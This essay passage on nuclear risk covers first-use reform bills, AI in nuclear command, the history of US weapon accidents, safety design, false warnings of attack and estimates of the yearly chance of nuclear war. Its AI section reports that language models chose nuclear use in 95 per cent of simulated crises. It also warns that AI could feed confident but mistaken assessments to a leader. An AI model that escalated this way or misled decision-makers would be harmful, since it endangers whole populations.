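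Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act in January 2025. It would require a president to get Congress's approval before using nuclear weapons first, but not before retaliating. In May, Representative Scott Peters introduced a bill that would require the secretary of defense to certify to Congress that an order for a first strike was valid and legal. Other bills would make it American policy never to use nuclear weapons first. None of these bills appears to have become law, and any that have not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

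Outside Congress, the legal scholar Matthew Waxman and the political scientist Richard Betts have proposed requiring the secretary of defense to certify that a launch order is genuine and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. They would drop both requirements during an enemy attack.

Knight-Boyle raises several objections to a second vote. Requiring one might violate the president's constitutional powers as commander in chief, and it would give an unelected official a veto. The president appoints the secretary of defense, so the secretary might not be much of a check. If the second person were dead, out of reach, or opposed to a launch, the United States might be unable to respond to an attack. Officials could also lose time arguing over whether an attack was imminent enough for the exception to apply.

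The need for speed is a good argument for letting one person order retaliation, and most reformers accept it, but it is a much weaker argument for a first strike when no attack is on its way. Defenders of the present system reply that the two are hard to tell apart in a war, and that an enemy might doubt American threats if a president needed permission to launch. Yet India and Pakistan say they decide collectively, and Lewis and Tertrais found little evidence that possible enemies take such systems less seriously.

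A no-first-use law raises a different disagreement about deterrence. The United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first. Supporters of this ambiguity believe it discourages large conventional, chemical or biological attacks on the United States and its allies. Opponents think it makes a nuclear war more likely to begin through fear or miscalculation.

William Perry and the policy analyst Tom Collina would instead give the president more time by taking land-based missiles off high alert and ending the option to launch them on warning of an attack. They argue that retaliation does not have to be immediate to deter an enemy. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems are meant to run continuously and often fail when technicians switch them back on. Weaver also argues that if Russia and the United States both took their missiles off alert, each might race to restore them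 in a crisis, and whichever finished first would have a reason to strike. The guidance problem might not apply to the missiles that replace the current ones. The race is harder to rule out, although submarines that can survive a first strike reduce what either side could gain by winning it.

Knight-Boyle concludes that nobody has found a reform without serious drawbacks, and that only abolishing nuclear weapons would remove the risk. But a reform with drawbacks could still be safer than the present system.

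### AI in nuclear command

Some components of nuclear command and control already use AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a February meeting of more than 60 specialists. The specialists discussed eight possible uses, including maintenance, communications, planning, early warning and advice to leaders. They saw fairly little danger in uses such as research, but thought AI advice during a launch decision could be extremely risky. Some also worried that faster systems would remove delays that give diplomats time to calm a crisis.

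No government is known to have given AI launch authority. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France publicly committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and an American defence law for the 2025 fiscal year also calls for a human in the loop. In September 2026 Lieu and Markey asked Trump to seek a commitment from Xi on human control at their meeting later that month, as reported in The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026).

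These promises may have been easy to make. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not want to hand their most important decision to a machine. AI is also less useful in nuclear strikes, which mostly aim at large targets chosen in advance, than in conventional battles with thousands of moving targets. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions, though the most secret projects might not appear in such documents.

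Researchers at King's College London found that language models chose to use nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. The result is a good reason not to give such models launch authority, but weak evidence that any government plans to.

AI could influence a launch even if a human makes the final decision. A president with less than ten minutes to decide has to rely on other people and machines to determine whether an attack is real and which responses are possible. If an AI system produced a confident but mistaken assessment, the president might not have time to find the error. Requiring a human to give the order would not ensure that the human had accurate information or enough time to question it.

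## Accidents with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons can harm people even if no leader orders their use. Armed forces store them, move them and maintain the aircraft and missiles that carry them, and accidents happen during all of this work. As far as anyone knows, no enemy and no civilian user of nuclear technology contributed to any accident on the official American list.

In most designs, a shell of conventional explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. For a full nuclear explosion, the shell has to go off at many points almost at once and squeeze the core evenly. A fire or a fall may set off the explosive at one point, which normally wrecks the weapon and scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could still happen if that one-sided blast squeezed the core enough, or if the weapon's firing system was triggered by mistake.

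Crews kept the cores of many early American bombs separate until the bombs were needed. In the late 1950s the United States began switching to sealed-pit weapons, which have the core built in. These were always ready to use, but a crash could now scatter plutonium over a wide area.

### How many accidents there have been

The American military calls a serious accident with a nuclear weapon a "broken arrow". The Pentagon lists 32 between 1950 and 1980 and none since. Its summaries, reprinted with comments in the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), show that 27 involved aircraft, three involved missiles, and one was an explosion at a depot where workers were taking old weapons apart. The Pentagon kept the details of the remaining one, a loss in the Atlantic in 1968, secret. All but one of the 32 had happened by the middle of 1968.

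The total depends on what counts as an accident. The official list had 17 entries in 1968 and 27 by 1977 (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014, *How Many Broken Arrows?*). The list still leaves out four accidents during launches of Thor missiles in the Pacific in 1962. Eric Schlosser, who wrote *Command and Control*, a history of these accidents, said that 16 of the 32 accidents could not have led to a nuclear explosion (Drollette, 2023, *Interview with Eric Schlosser*).

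The list omits a fire that Schlosser thinks was more dangerous than any of those 16. In January 1961 a fighter at Lakenheath, an American air base in England, dropped its fuel tanks on the runway as the pilot started the engines. The fuel caught fire, and flames surrounded a hydrogen bomb under the aircraft. Firefighters put out the fire before the bomb's explosive went off, and the American and British governments denied that anything had happened.

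Internal records contain far more cases. The Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, a secret document of October 1967 that Schlosser obtained, has about 1,000 entries covering less than ten years. Many of them are trivial, so the total is not a count of broken arrows. Schlosser also found records of at least 700 "significant" accidents and incidents between 1950 and 1968, involving 1,250 weapons, according to Truthdig's *When the Eastern Seaboard Nearly Became a Fallout Zone*. Some mistakes never reached any list. The physicist Harold Agnew told Schlosser that in 1960 he watched a crew at a NATO base unload an atomic bomb by pulling out its arming wires, which started the arming sequence.

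Much less is known about accidents in the other eight nuclear-armed states. A few became public because they were hard to hide. The Soviet submarine K-219 sank in the Atlantic in 1986 after an explosion in one of its missile tubes, and in 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided underwater. Schlosser guesses that the Soviet Union had many more accidents, because its industry had a high accident rate.

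### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber was flying over North Carolina on airborne alert, a programme that kept armed bombers in the air at all times. Its right wing failed and it broke up near Goldsboro. Two four-megaton hydrogen bombs fell out, each more than 200 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Three of the eight crew died.

Engineers at Sandia, the American laboratory responsible for the weapons' non-nuclear parts, worked out what happened to each bomb. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarises their report. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out safety pins that a crew member would normally have removed. The first bomb then behaved as if the crew had dropped it on a target. Its generator supplied power, its pressure switches operated, its parachute opened, its timer ran and its batteries came on.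 When it hit the ground, a switch in the nose sent the signal to fire.

The one barrier that held was the arm/safe switch in each bomb, which the crew controlled from the aircraft. They had left both switches on "safe", so the signal never reached the detonators.

The second bomb's parachute did not open, which stopped the arming sequence early. The impact turned its arm/safe switch to "armed" but also broke the electrical contacts inside. Official accounts differ on whether the bomb's conventional explosive went off. A part of the bomb that contains uranium is still buried in a field, and the Air Force bought the right to stop anyone from digging there.

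Breaking Defense (2013) responded to alarming newspaper reports about Goldsboro by urging readers to be rational about the risks. The last switch did work in that accident, but Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes an internal Sandia film in which engineers say that switches of this kind had operated by accident in about 30 other incidents. Those incidents show that the switch was not reliable enough to be the only safeguard, though nobody can calculate a probability of failure from them without knowing how many switches were in service.

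### Palomares, 1966, and Thule, 1968

Airborne alert continued for another seven years. On 17 January 1966 a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker while refuelling above Palomares, a village in southern Spain. Seven of the eleven men on the two aircraft died. Two bombs hit the ground and their conventional explosive went off, scattering plutonium over the fields. A third bomb landed nearly intact. The fourth fell into the Mediterranean, and the US Navy took until April to recover it. American crews shipped about 1,400 tonnes of contaminated soil and plants to the United States.

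On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out in a B-52 near Thule, an American base in Greenland. The crew bailed out, one of them died, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the runway. All four of its hydrogen bombs broke up or burned, and the clean-up took four months. Denmark, which governed Greenland, did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory.

At Palomares and Thule, the aircraft crashed and conventional explosives in the bombs detonated, but the design of the cores prevented a nuclear explosion. Unlike at Goldsboro, the arming system did not run through its sequence.

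Within days of the Thule crash, the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, ordered nuclear weapons off the aircraft on airborne alert, and the Pentagon ended the programme that year. It cited the accidents, the cost, and new missiles that could survive an attack without being in the air. Senior defence officials had been trying to end the programme for several years before the crash, according to Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013).

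### Damascus, Arkansas, 1980

The Titan II was a large missile kept in an underground silo with its liquid fuel already loaded. On the evening of 18 September 1980, a maintenance team at a silo near Damascus, Arkansas, forgot to bring the correct wrench and used an unauthorised one, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Titan II Missile Silo Explosion 09.19.1980* (2015). Its nearly nine-pound socket came off, fell more than 60 feet, bounced into the missile and pierced a fuel tank.

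Fuel vapour filled the silo while the Air Force evacuated the crew and about 1,400 residents. The vapour exploded at about three the next morning, as two technicians who had gone in to investigate were trying to leave. The blast threw the silo's 740-tonne door into the air and the nine-megaton warhead several hundred feet. One airman, David Livingston, died and 21 others were injured. The warhead was damaged, but its explosive did not go off and no radioactive material leaked.

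Air Force investigators blamed human error and praised the silo and the warhead, according to the National Park Service's *Titan II ICBM Launch Complex 374-7 Site* (2000). A separate committee found the missile reliable but unforgiving. This is a weak defence of a weapon that people had to maintain every day, because someone was bound to drop a tool eventually. The same silo had leaked a cloud of toxic vapour across a highway in 1978.

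### Minot to Barksdale, 2007

In August 2007 the Air Force was moving old cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. Crews were supposed to remove the nuclear warheads, then hang the missiles under a B-52 on two frames called pylons, six missiles to each. On 30 August the aircraft took off with the warheads still inside the six missiles on one pylon.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a change of plan. Staff at Minot replaced one of the scheduled pylons with another but did not update the documents that crews used for their daily work. The crews therefore collected the original pylon, which nobody had prepared.

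Four groups should have caught the error:

- The crew that opened the storage building did not properly check which missiles had warheads, a job that should take about 45 minutes.
- The crew that towed the missiles was already attaching the trailer while that check was supposed to be under way.
- The aircraft's crew chief accepted the load without verifying it.
- The flight crew inspected only one pylon, the one without warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*.

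The missiles then sat at Barksdale for nine hours before the crew that came to unload them followed the procedure and found the warheads.

A nuclear explosion was very unlikely, but for most of a day nobody responsible for six nuclear warheads knew where they were. Minot had also dropped or weakened older safeguards. Crews had once signed for each bomber weapon by serial number whenever it changed hands, and had marked unarmed missiles with placards and orange cones. By 2007 they no longer signed for the weapons, and they marked unarmed missiles with a sheet of paper somewhere on the pylon.

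### How engineers made the weapons safer

The first principle is one-point safety. A weapon is one-point safe if setting off its explosive at any single point produces practically no nuclear yield. The American standard allows no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a yield above four pounds of TNT. According to Wellerstein, some early designs did not meet this requirement. One-point safety matters in a crash like Palomares, but it would not have helped at Goldsboro, where the danger was that the firing system would set off the whole shell as designed.

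Strong links and weak links deal with that danger. A strong link is a switch that keeps electricity away from the detonators and closes only when it receives a particular pattern of signals, which a short circuit would be very unlikely to produce. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to fire, but that fails at a lower temperature or under less stress than the strong link. In a fire, the weak link should make the weapon useless before the strong link can break down. (Permissive action links, the code locks, are meant to stop unauthorised people instead.)

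Sandia's engineers also designed sensors that complete an arming circuit only when they detect the conditions of real use, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. Air Force officers were annoyed when the engineers called these devices "goofproofers", and replied that they had no "goof off" personnel (National Security Archive, 2022).

Insensitive high explosive is much harder to set off by fire or impact, so an accident is less likely to cause a nuclear explosion or scatter plutonium. But it is heavier for the same energy, and the United States still uses the more sensitive kind in its submarine warheads, where weight matters most.

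These improvements reached the arsenal slowly. In the mid-1970s Sandia's engineers concluded that they could not predict how some weapons would behave in a severe accident, and named four types that needed urgent attention. One was the B53 bomb, which was closely related to the warhead at Damascus. Senior officials reasoned that since no accidental detonation had happened, they could wait for more studies and better replacements. The Defense Department accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979, the year before the Damascus explosion.

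### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Researchers disagree about whether good management can prevent such accidents indefinitely. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that it cannot in systems that combine interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, with tight coupling, where a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow called serious accidents in these systems "normal" because he considered them inevitable, even if rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since they make the system more complex.

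Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley were more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations that did dangerous work with few serious failures. They attributed this record to leaders who put safety first, backups for people and equipment, constant training, and a habit of learning from small mistakes. Their work became known as high-reliability theory.

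The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He considered this a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the military had every reason to avoid a nuclear accident and had plenty of money and discipline. There had also been no accidental nuclear war or detonation, which seemed to favour high-reliability theory. So Sagan used archives to study how the system had worked from day to day. High-reliability theory predicted that backups would catch errors and that organisations would learn from them. Perrow's theory predicted hidden dangers, backups that caused trouble, and official reports in which mistakes were hidden or blamed on junior staff.

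Sagan found much of what Perrow's theory predicted. The Thule crash is the best example. The bomber was there to watch a radar station that would warn of a Soviet missile attack. If the station went silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked or had merely broken down. This backup was meant to prevent a mistaken war, but the aircraft carried hydrogen bombs. If one had detonated near the station, commanders could have lost contact with the station and the bomber together, as they would have expected in a real attack, and the accident could have helped to start a war.

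La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had exaggerated the disagreement. The Berkeley group had described how certain organisations achieved unusual reliability, but had never claimed that any organisation could rule out accidents. Another objection is that Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because any serious accident seems to confirm it and supporters can attribute a long period without one to luck.

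Minot doesn't fit neatly into either theory. The work was slow and fairly simple, and any of four groups could have stopped it, so it was hardly a normal accident in Perrow's sense. Sagan gave a better explanation in a later article on redundancy, where he argued that people who know others will also check may check less carefully themselves. Four checks then protect much less than four independent ones would. But the Defense Science Board found that the same organisation had handled its weapons competently for decades and had declined as senior officers paid less attention. That supports the Berkeley group's view that management matters, but also suggests that good management may not last.

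### Why secrecy slows learning

The armed forces often investigate their own nuclear accidents and decide who may read the results, whereas an airline crash usually leads to a public report by investigators who do not work for the airline. An officer who reports a mistake may damage a career, and a service that publicises one may lose a weapon or a base. According to a 1959 Sandia study, an accidental detonation could provoke a public reaction leading to "disastrous curtailment of military readiness". The prospect of such a reaction gives the armed forces a reason to hide accidents as well as to prevent them.

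Secrecy kept information even from the people responsible for safety, who cannot correct faults that users do not report. The same 1959 study called for the Defense Department to report all accidents and incidents to the agency that developed the weapons. Yet when Schlosser showed the list of about 1,000 cases to Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, who had been Sandia's leading safety engineers during the Cold War, neither had seen it before, and they had not heard of many of the incidents.

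Stevens's later history of Sandia's safety work describes the Pentagon's response to warnings in 1974 as "mostly delaying actions". In the 1980s officials also avoided questions about a short-range missile that B-52s carried while on alert on the ground. In 1990, after Congress took up the matter and the *Washington Post* reported it, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney banned crews from loading the missile on those aircraft in peacetime. Some secrecy is still necessary. Stevens wanted fewer people to receive detailed weapon manuals, because the manuals could teach a saboteur how to set off a bomb.

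Investigators were more open about Minot. Air Force generals carried out the first inquiry, and the Defense Science Board carried out and published a separate one. The board's panel was not entirely independent, since its chairman, Larry Welch, had once been the Air Force's top general, but it reported bluntly that for at least a decade official reviews had warned of declining attention to nuclear weapons, with little lasting response. Inspectors had also missed the shortcuts at Minot, partly because some inspections required a unit to prepare only one aircraft.

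The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticises a later review, led by former defense secretary James Schlesinger, for promoting nuclear weapons instead of concentrating on fixing the problems. More inspection was not a complete answer. Three and a half years after the flight, the Defense Science Board found progress but recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units, according to Kristensen's *Defense Science Board*.

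### Design and luck

No nuclear weapon is known to have detonated by accident since 1945. This record rules out a very high risk, but the risk could still have been high enough to worry about. If the chance of an accidental detonation had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had a 44 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 3.6 per cent a year, it would have had a 5 per cent chance. After the accidents of the 1960s, American officials set a target of no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year for the whole arsenal, according to the National Security Archive. Confirming from the record alone that the arsenal meets this target would take about three million years without a detonation.

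The accidents provide better evidence. According to the Pentagon's summaries, conventional explosive went off in ten of the 32 accidents. In eight of these, no core was in place, so a nuclear explosion was impossible. This safeguard was a result of good design rather than luck, but the United States gave it up when it adopted sealed-pit weapons. The other two were Palomares and a 1958 crash near Abilene, Texas, in which the explosive of a hydrogen bomb went off without a nuclear yield. They suggest that the cores in those bombs resisted a one-sided blast, though two accidents are a very small sample.

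The outcome at Goldsboro owed more to luck. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk of an accidental detonation negligible, partly because four separate mechanisms had to operate before a sealed-pit weapon could explode. If each of four barriers fails one time in 100, and the failures are independent, all four will fail once in 100 million times. But at Goldsboro the break-up of the aircraft set off most of the arming sequence by itself. If one event defeats three of the barriers, the chance of disaster is the chance that the fourth fails, or one in 100. The remaining barrier at Goldsboro was a switch, which the crew had correctly left on "safe", but it was luck that this switch did not have the fault found in others.

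American weapons are almost certainly safer now, because the designs are better, there are far fewer of them, and bombers no longer carry them on routine patrols. Schlosser agrees, but argues that any risk above zero means an accidental detonation will happen eventually. That is true only if the risk never falls towards zero, and "eventually" could mean a million years. The practical question is how large the risk is, and Stevens wrote that nobody can ever really know.

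The risk of an accident is even harder to judge for the newer nuclear-armed states. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, some of them to check one-point safety, while North Korea has carried out six and Pakistan tested only in May 1998. Both countries may have copied safer designs or may store the cores separately, but neither government has published enough for outsiders to tell.

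## False warnings of attack and the yearly chance of nuclear war

An inadvertent nuclear war is one begun in the mistaken belief that an attack is under way. A false warning can start such a war even if every lock, code and safety switch works as designed, because the leader gives a valid order and the crews carry it out correctly.

### From an error to a launch

Several things have to go wrong in a row for a false warning to start a nuclear war. A sensor, computer or person produces signs of an attack that is not happening, and the staff who watch the warning system fail to dismiss them. A leader then has only minutes to decide, and orders a launch before the supposed missiles are due to land.

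After a run of false alarms, two senators explained that the American warning system has a check at each step (Hart and Goldwater, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, 1980). Satellites and ground radars detect missiles in different ways, so a fault that affects one should not affect the other. Duty officers at four command posts compare the readings in a "missile display conference". One of these posts belongs to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses warnings of attack. If NORAD's commander thinks the threat may be real, more senior officers join a "threat assessment conference", and some forces take protective steps, such as starting bomber engines. The president joins only at the third stage, the "missile attack conference".

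Most false alarms end early. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America, but only four threat assessment conferences, the next stage, and no missile attack conference, the final stage.

The last check is the leader's willingness to wait. Under launch on warning, leaders can decide to fire on evidence from one type of sensor. Launch under attack requires evidence from two types, which makes a mistake less likely but takes longer. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates that a Russian leader facing missiles from the American mainland would have about 16 minutes to decide under the first policy and 11 under the second. If the missiles came from a submarine near the coast, there might be no time to decide.

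These checks are weakest in a crisis. According to the analyst Bruce Blair, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy, and signs of attack from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis the intelligence would already be alarming, so one faulty sensor could produce a high-confidence warning.

### Five known errors

| Case | Cause | Duration | What stopped it |
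|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 9 November 1979 | A simulated Soviet attack appeared on live screens | Six to eight minutes | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| United States, 3 and 6 June 1980 | A faulty chip put false numbers into warning messages | 32 and 17 minutes | Sensors showed no missiles, and the command posts' screens disagreed |
| Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 | A satellite system mistook sunlight on high clouds for missile launches | About 20 minutes, until no missiles had landed | The duty officer judged the alarm false, and radars saw nothing |
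| Russia, 25 January 1995 | Radar crews did not know about a Norwegian research rocket | Several minutes | The rocket flew away from Russia |
| India and Pakistan, 9 March 2022 | An Indian crew accidentally launched a real cruise missile | About seven minutes | The missile had no warhead, and Pakistan did not retaliate |

The 1979 alarm occurred when software for testing NORAD's computers somehow sent a simulated attack to the live display. Investigators could not reproduce the failure, and in a letter published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the well-known story that someone loaded a training tape into the wrong computer a distortion.

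The screens showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines alone. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that staff had noticed inconsistencies within about a minute and had ruled out an attack in less than six, according to a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.

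Brown also told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. Yet on 5 and 6 March 1980, test data twice entered the warning system as real, according to the Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980). In the first case, a radar's computer had processed a simulated target as real. The new rules had addressed only one of the ways test data could enter the system.

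The alarms of June 1980 had a different cause. NORAD continually tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip apparently began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. At Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, the screens showed two missiles, then 200, and later 2,020. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

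NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so the staff there never saw the false numbers. They also couldn't see what their computer was sending to everyone else. After the first alarm, technicians installed a program to catch the error and ran the system in the same configuration to find its source. The error came back on 6 June, the program did not catch it in time, and the crews started their engines again. Brown's memorandum to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), mentions an earlier alarm on 28 May, which lasted six seconds.

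According to Robert Gates, later the CIA's director, a telephone call woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning with a warning of about 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when he learned it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, but the hour and the rising count also fit 3 June 1980, when the alarm began at about 2:26 a.m.

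Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war, because trained people had judged the data correctly. This seems right for those two days, but Scott Sagan argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that tensions were low in November 1979 but rose within months, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

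Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. A warning system has its own version of the always/never dilemma, since making it slower to raise an alarm also makes it more likely to miss an attack.

The Soviet alarm of 1983 came in a much more dangerous period, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the satellite command centre when its computer reported five American missiles. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, he later explained that he expected a real attack to be massive and that the radars had detected nothing.

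Petrov made a good decision under great pressure, and popular accounts often credit him with preventing a nuclear war, but at least three higher command centres would still have had to assess the alarm. Soviet forces had mainly prepared to absorb an attack and then retaliate. A warning would probably have led at most to a preliminary command that readied them, and a launch would have had to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Nobody can know how his superiors would have reacted if he had told them the attack was real.

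In 1995 a false warning reached Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin. Norwegian and American scientists had launched a large rocket to study the northern lights, and a Russian radar station 470 miles away detected it (Gizmodo, *One of Russia's Last Remaining Early-Warning Satellites Just Died*). Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews, and the rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Barrett and colleagues know of no other false alarm in which an American or Russian leader explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response. It is unclear how seriously Yeltsin considered it, since relations with the United States were fairly good and a single rocket flying away from Russia was weak evidence of an attack.

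Unlike a false warning, India's error in 2022 involved a real missile. An air force crew accidentally launched a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and damaged property but killed nobody. Pakistan's radars tracked it but could not show whether it had a warhead or why India had fired it. India did not publicly admit the mistake for two days. It first blamed a technical malfunction, then dismissed three officers for breaking procedures. A prompt telephone call would have helped more than better sensors.

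This list of cases is incomplete. Barrett and colleagues note that NORAD stopped releasing its false-alarm figures in the mid-1980s, and the other nuclear-armed states publish even less.

### The fault-tree model

Barrett and colleagues used this kind of history to estimate the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a method from engineering that is used to study accidents at nuclear power stations. A fault tree is a diagram with the unwanted event at the top and the conditions that could produce it below. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of conditions that must all hold, and adds the rates of events when any one of them would be enough.

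For each type of alarm, the model multiplies the number of alarms a year by the chance that every later check fails. It adds the results to get a yearly rate of mistaken launches, *x*. The chance of at least one mistaken launch in a year is 1 − e^(−*x*), which almost equals *x* when *x* is small.

The number of alarms comes from American records for 1977 to 1983, which list between 43 and 255 display conferences a year about possible threats, and either zero or two threat assessment conferences a year. Barrett and colleagues took 2 per cent a year as the most likely chance of a crisis, because the Cuban missile crisis was arguably the only one in 50 years, and 6 per cent as the maximum. They assumed that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. At 2 per cent a year and three weeks per crisis, the two countries would spend an average of only about ten hours a year in crisis.

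An alarm is most dangerous if time runs out before anyone can explain it. In the model, the probability of this is e^(−*w*/*y*), where *w* is the time available and *y* is the average time staff need to resolve an alarm. If staff need two minutes on average, an alarm will remain unexplained 0.7 per cent of the time when ten minutes are available and 14 per cent of the time when only four are.

The hardest input to estimate is the chance that a leader who received a convincing false warning would launch, since no leader has done so. Barrett and colleagues used a standard formula for events that have not yet happened, which treats every probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then adjusts for the cases in which the event could have happened but did not. Because there is only one such case, the 1995 rocket, the formula gives a wide 90 per cent range, from about 3 to 78 per cent,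 with an average of about 33 per cent.

Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with different input values. The median result was a 0.9 per cent chance of a mistaken launch each year and the mean was 2 per cent, but the 90 per cent range ran from 0.02 to 7 per cent, a factor of 350. About half of the mean risk came from calm periods. When they assumed that leaders would never believe a warning outside a crisis, the median fell to 0.3 per cent and the range widened to a factor of 5,000, from 0.001 to 5 per cent.

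Some of the assumptions probably make the estimate too high. The model treats Soviet and Russian procedures as equivalent to American ones, although Soviet forces mostly planned to wait for explosions. It also takes its crisis rate mainly from the Cold War, and its alarm rates are more than 40 years old. But it leaves out many ways the system could fail, as well as any war that a leader starts deliberately. Barrett and colleagues put more weight on the range than on any single figure.

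### What experts and forecasters think

Surveys can cover every route to nuclear war, including deliberate attack and the escalation of a conventional war. The largest is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network, 2024). It asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters (*Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, 2024).

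In an earlier forecasting tournament, 13 nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 8 per cent, while 88 superforecasters put it at 4 per cent. It is hard to say which group to trust more. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions settled within months or a few years, and that skill may not carry over to rare events decades away. The specialists know more about the weapons, but people who worry about nuclear war may be more likely to choose the field.

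A newer pilot study by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also compared skilled forecasters with specialists to see how much they agreed and whether forecasting could help governments reduce the danger of nuclear war.

The table converts the main estimates to yearly figures. They measure different events, so they should not all match.

| Source | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | American or Russian launch because of a false alarm | 0.9% (range 0.02–7%) |
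| Martin Hellman, as cited by Barrett and colleagues | Failure of deterrence between the United States and Russia, for any reason | About 1% |
| Experts, 2024 survey | Nuclear weapons kill more than ten million people | About 0.24% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 survey | Nuclear weapons kill more than ten million people | About 0.05% |

Barrett and colleagues' median estimate for one route to war between one pair of states is nearly four times the experts' estimate for all routes and all states. Either the model overestimates the risk, the experts underestimate it, or the experts expect many mistaken launches to kill fewer than ten million people. The model's assumptions about leaders make the first explanation seem most likely, but the evidence doesn't rule out the others.

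### What 81 years without a nuclear war can show

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the risk of nuclear war were a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of having none in 81 years would be 0.99^81, or about 44 per cent. As with accidental detonations, the absence of nuclear war is therefore compatible with a 1 per cent yearly risk.

The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for events that have never happened. After *n* years without the event, the 95 per cent upper bound on its yearly chance is about 3/*n*. For 81 years without nuclear war, the bound is about 3.7 per cent. If the yearly chance were higher, a record this long would have had less than about a 5 per cent chance of occurring. The rule excludes only high risks, so it cannot be used to choose between an estimate of 1 per cent and one of 0.1 per cent.

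Both calculations assume that the risk is the same every year, but conditions have changed. Until 1949 only one state had the bomb, so no two nuclear-armed states could fight each other. Leaders did not have to decide within minutes until both sides had long-range missiles. Barrett and colleagues counted only from 1975, when they think the present warning procedures began. Their 37 years of data gave an upper bound of 8 per cent, and extending the count to 51 years, up to 2026, still gives almost 6 per cent. The end of New START or a war involving nuclear-armed states could also make next year more dangerous than average.

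Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* points out that even a low yearly risk adds up over time. As with accidents, this does not make war inevitable if the risk keeps falling. If the risk began at 1 per cent a year and fell steadily, halving every decade, the total chance of war would never exceed about 14 per cent, however long the weapons lasted.

Survivorship bias also makes the long peace since 1945 weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a nuclear war had destroyed civilisation in 1962, nobody would be here to count the years of peace. But a war that killed ten million people would have left billions to record it, so the bias is serious for wars that could end civilisation and small for more limited ones.

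### Hostile pairs, alert levels and civilian reactors

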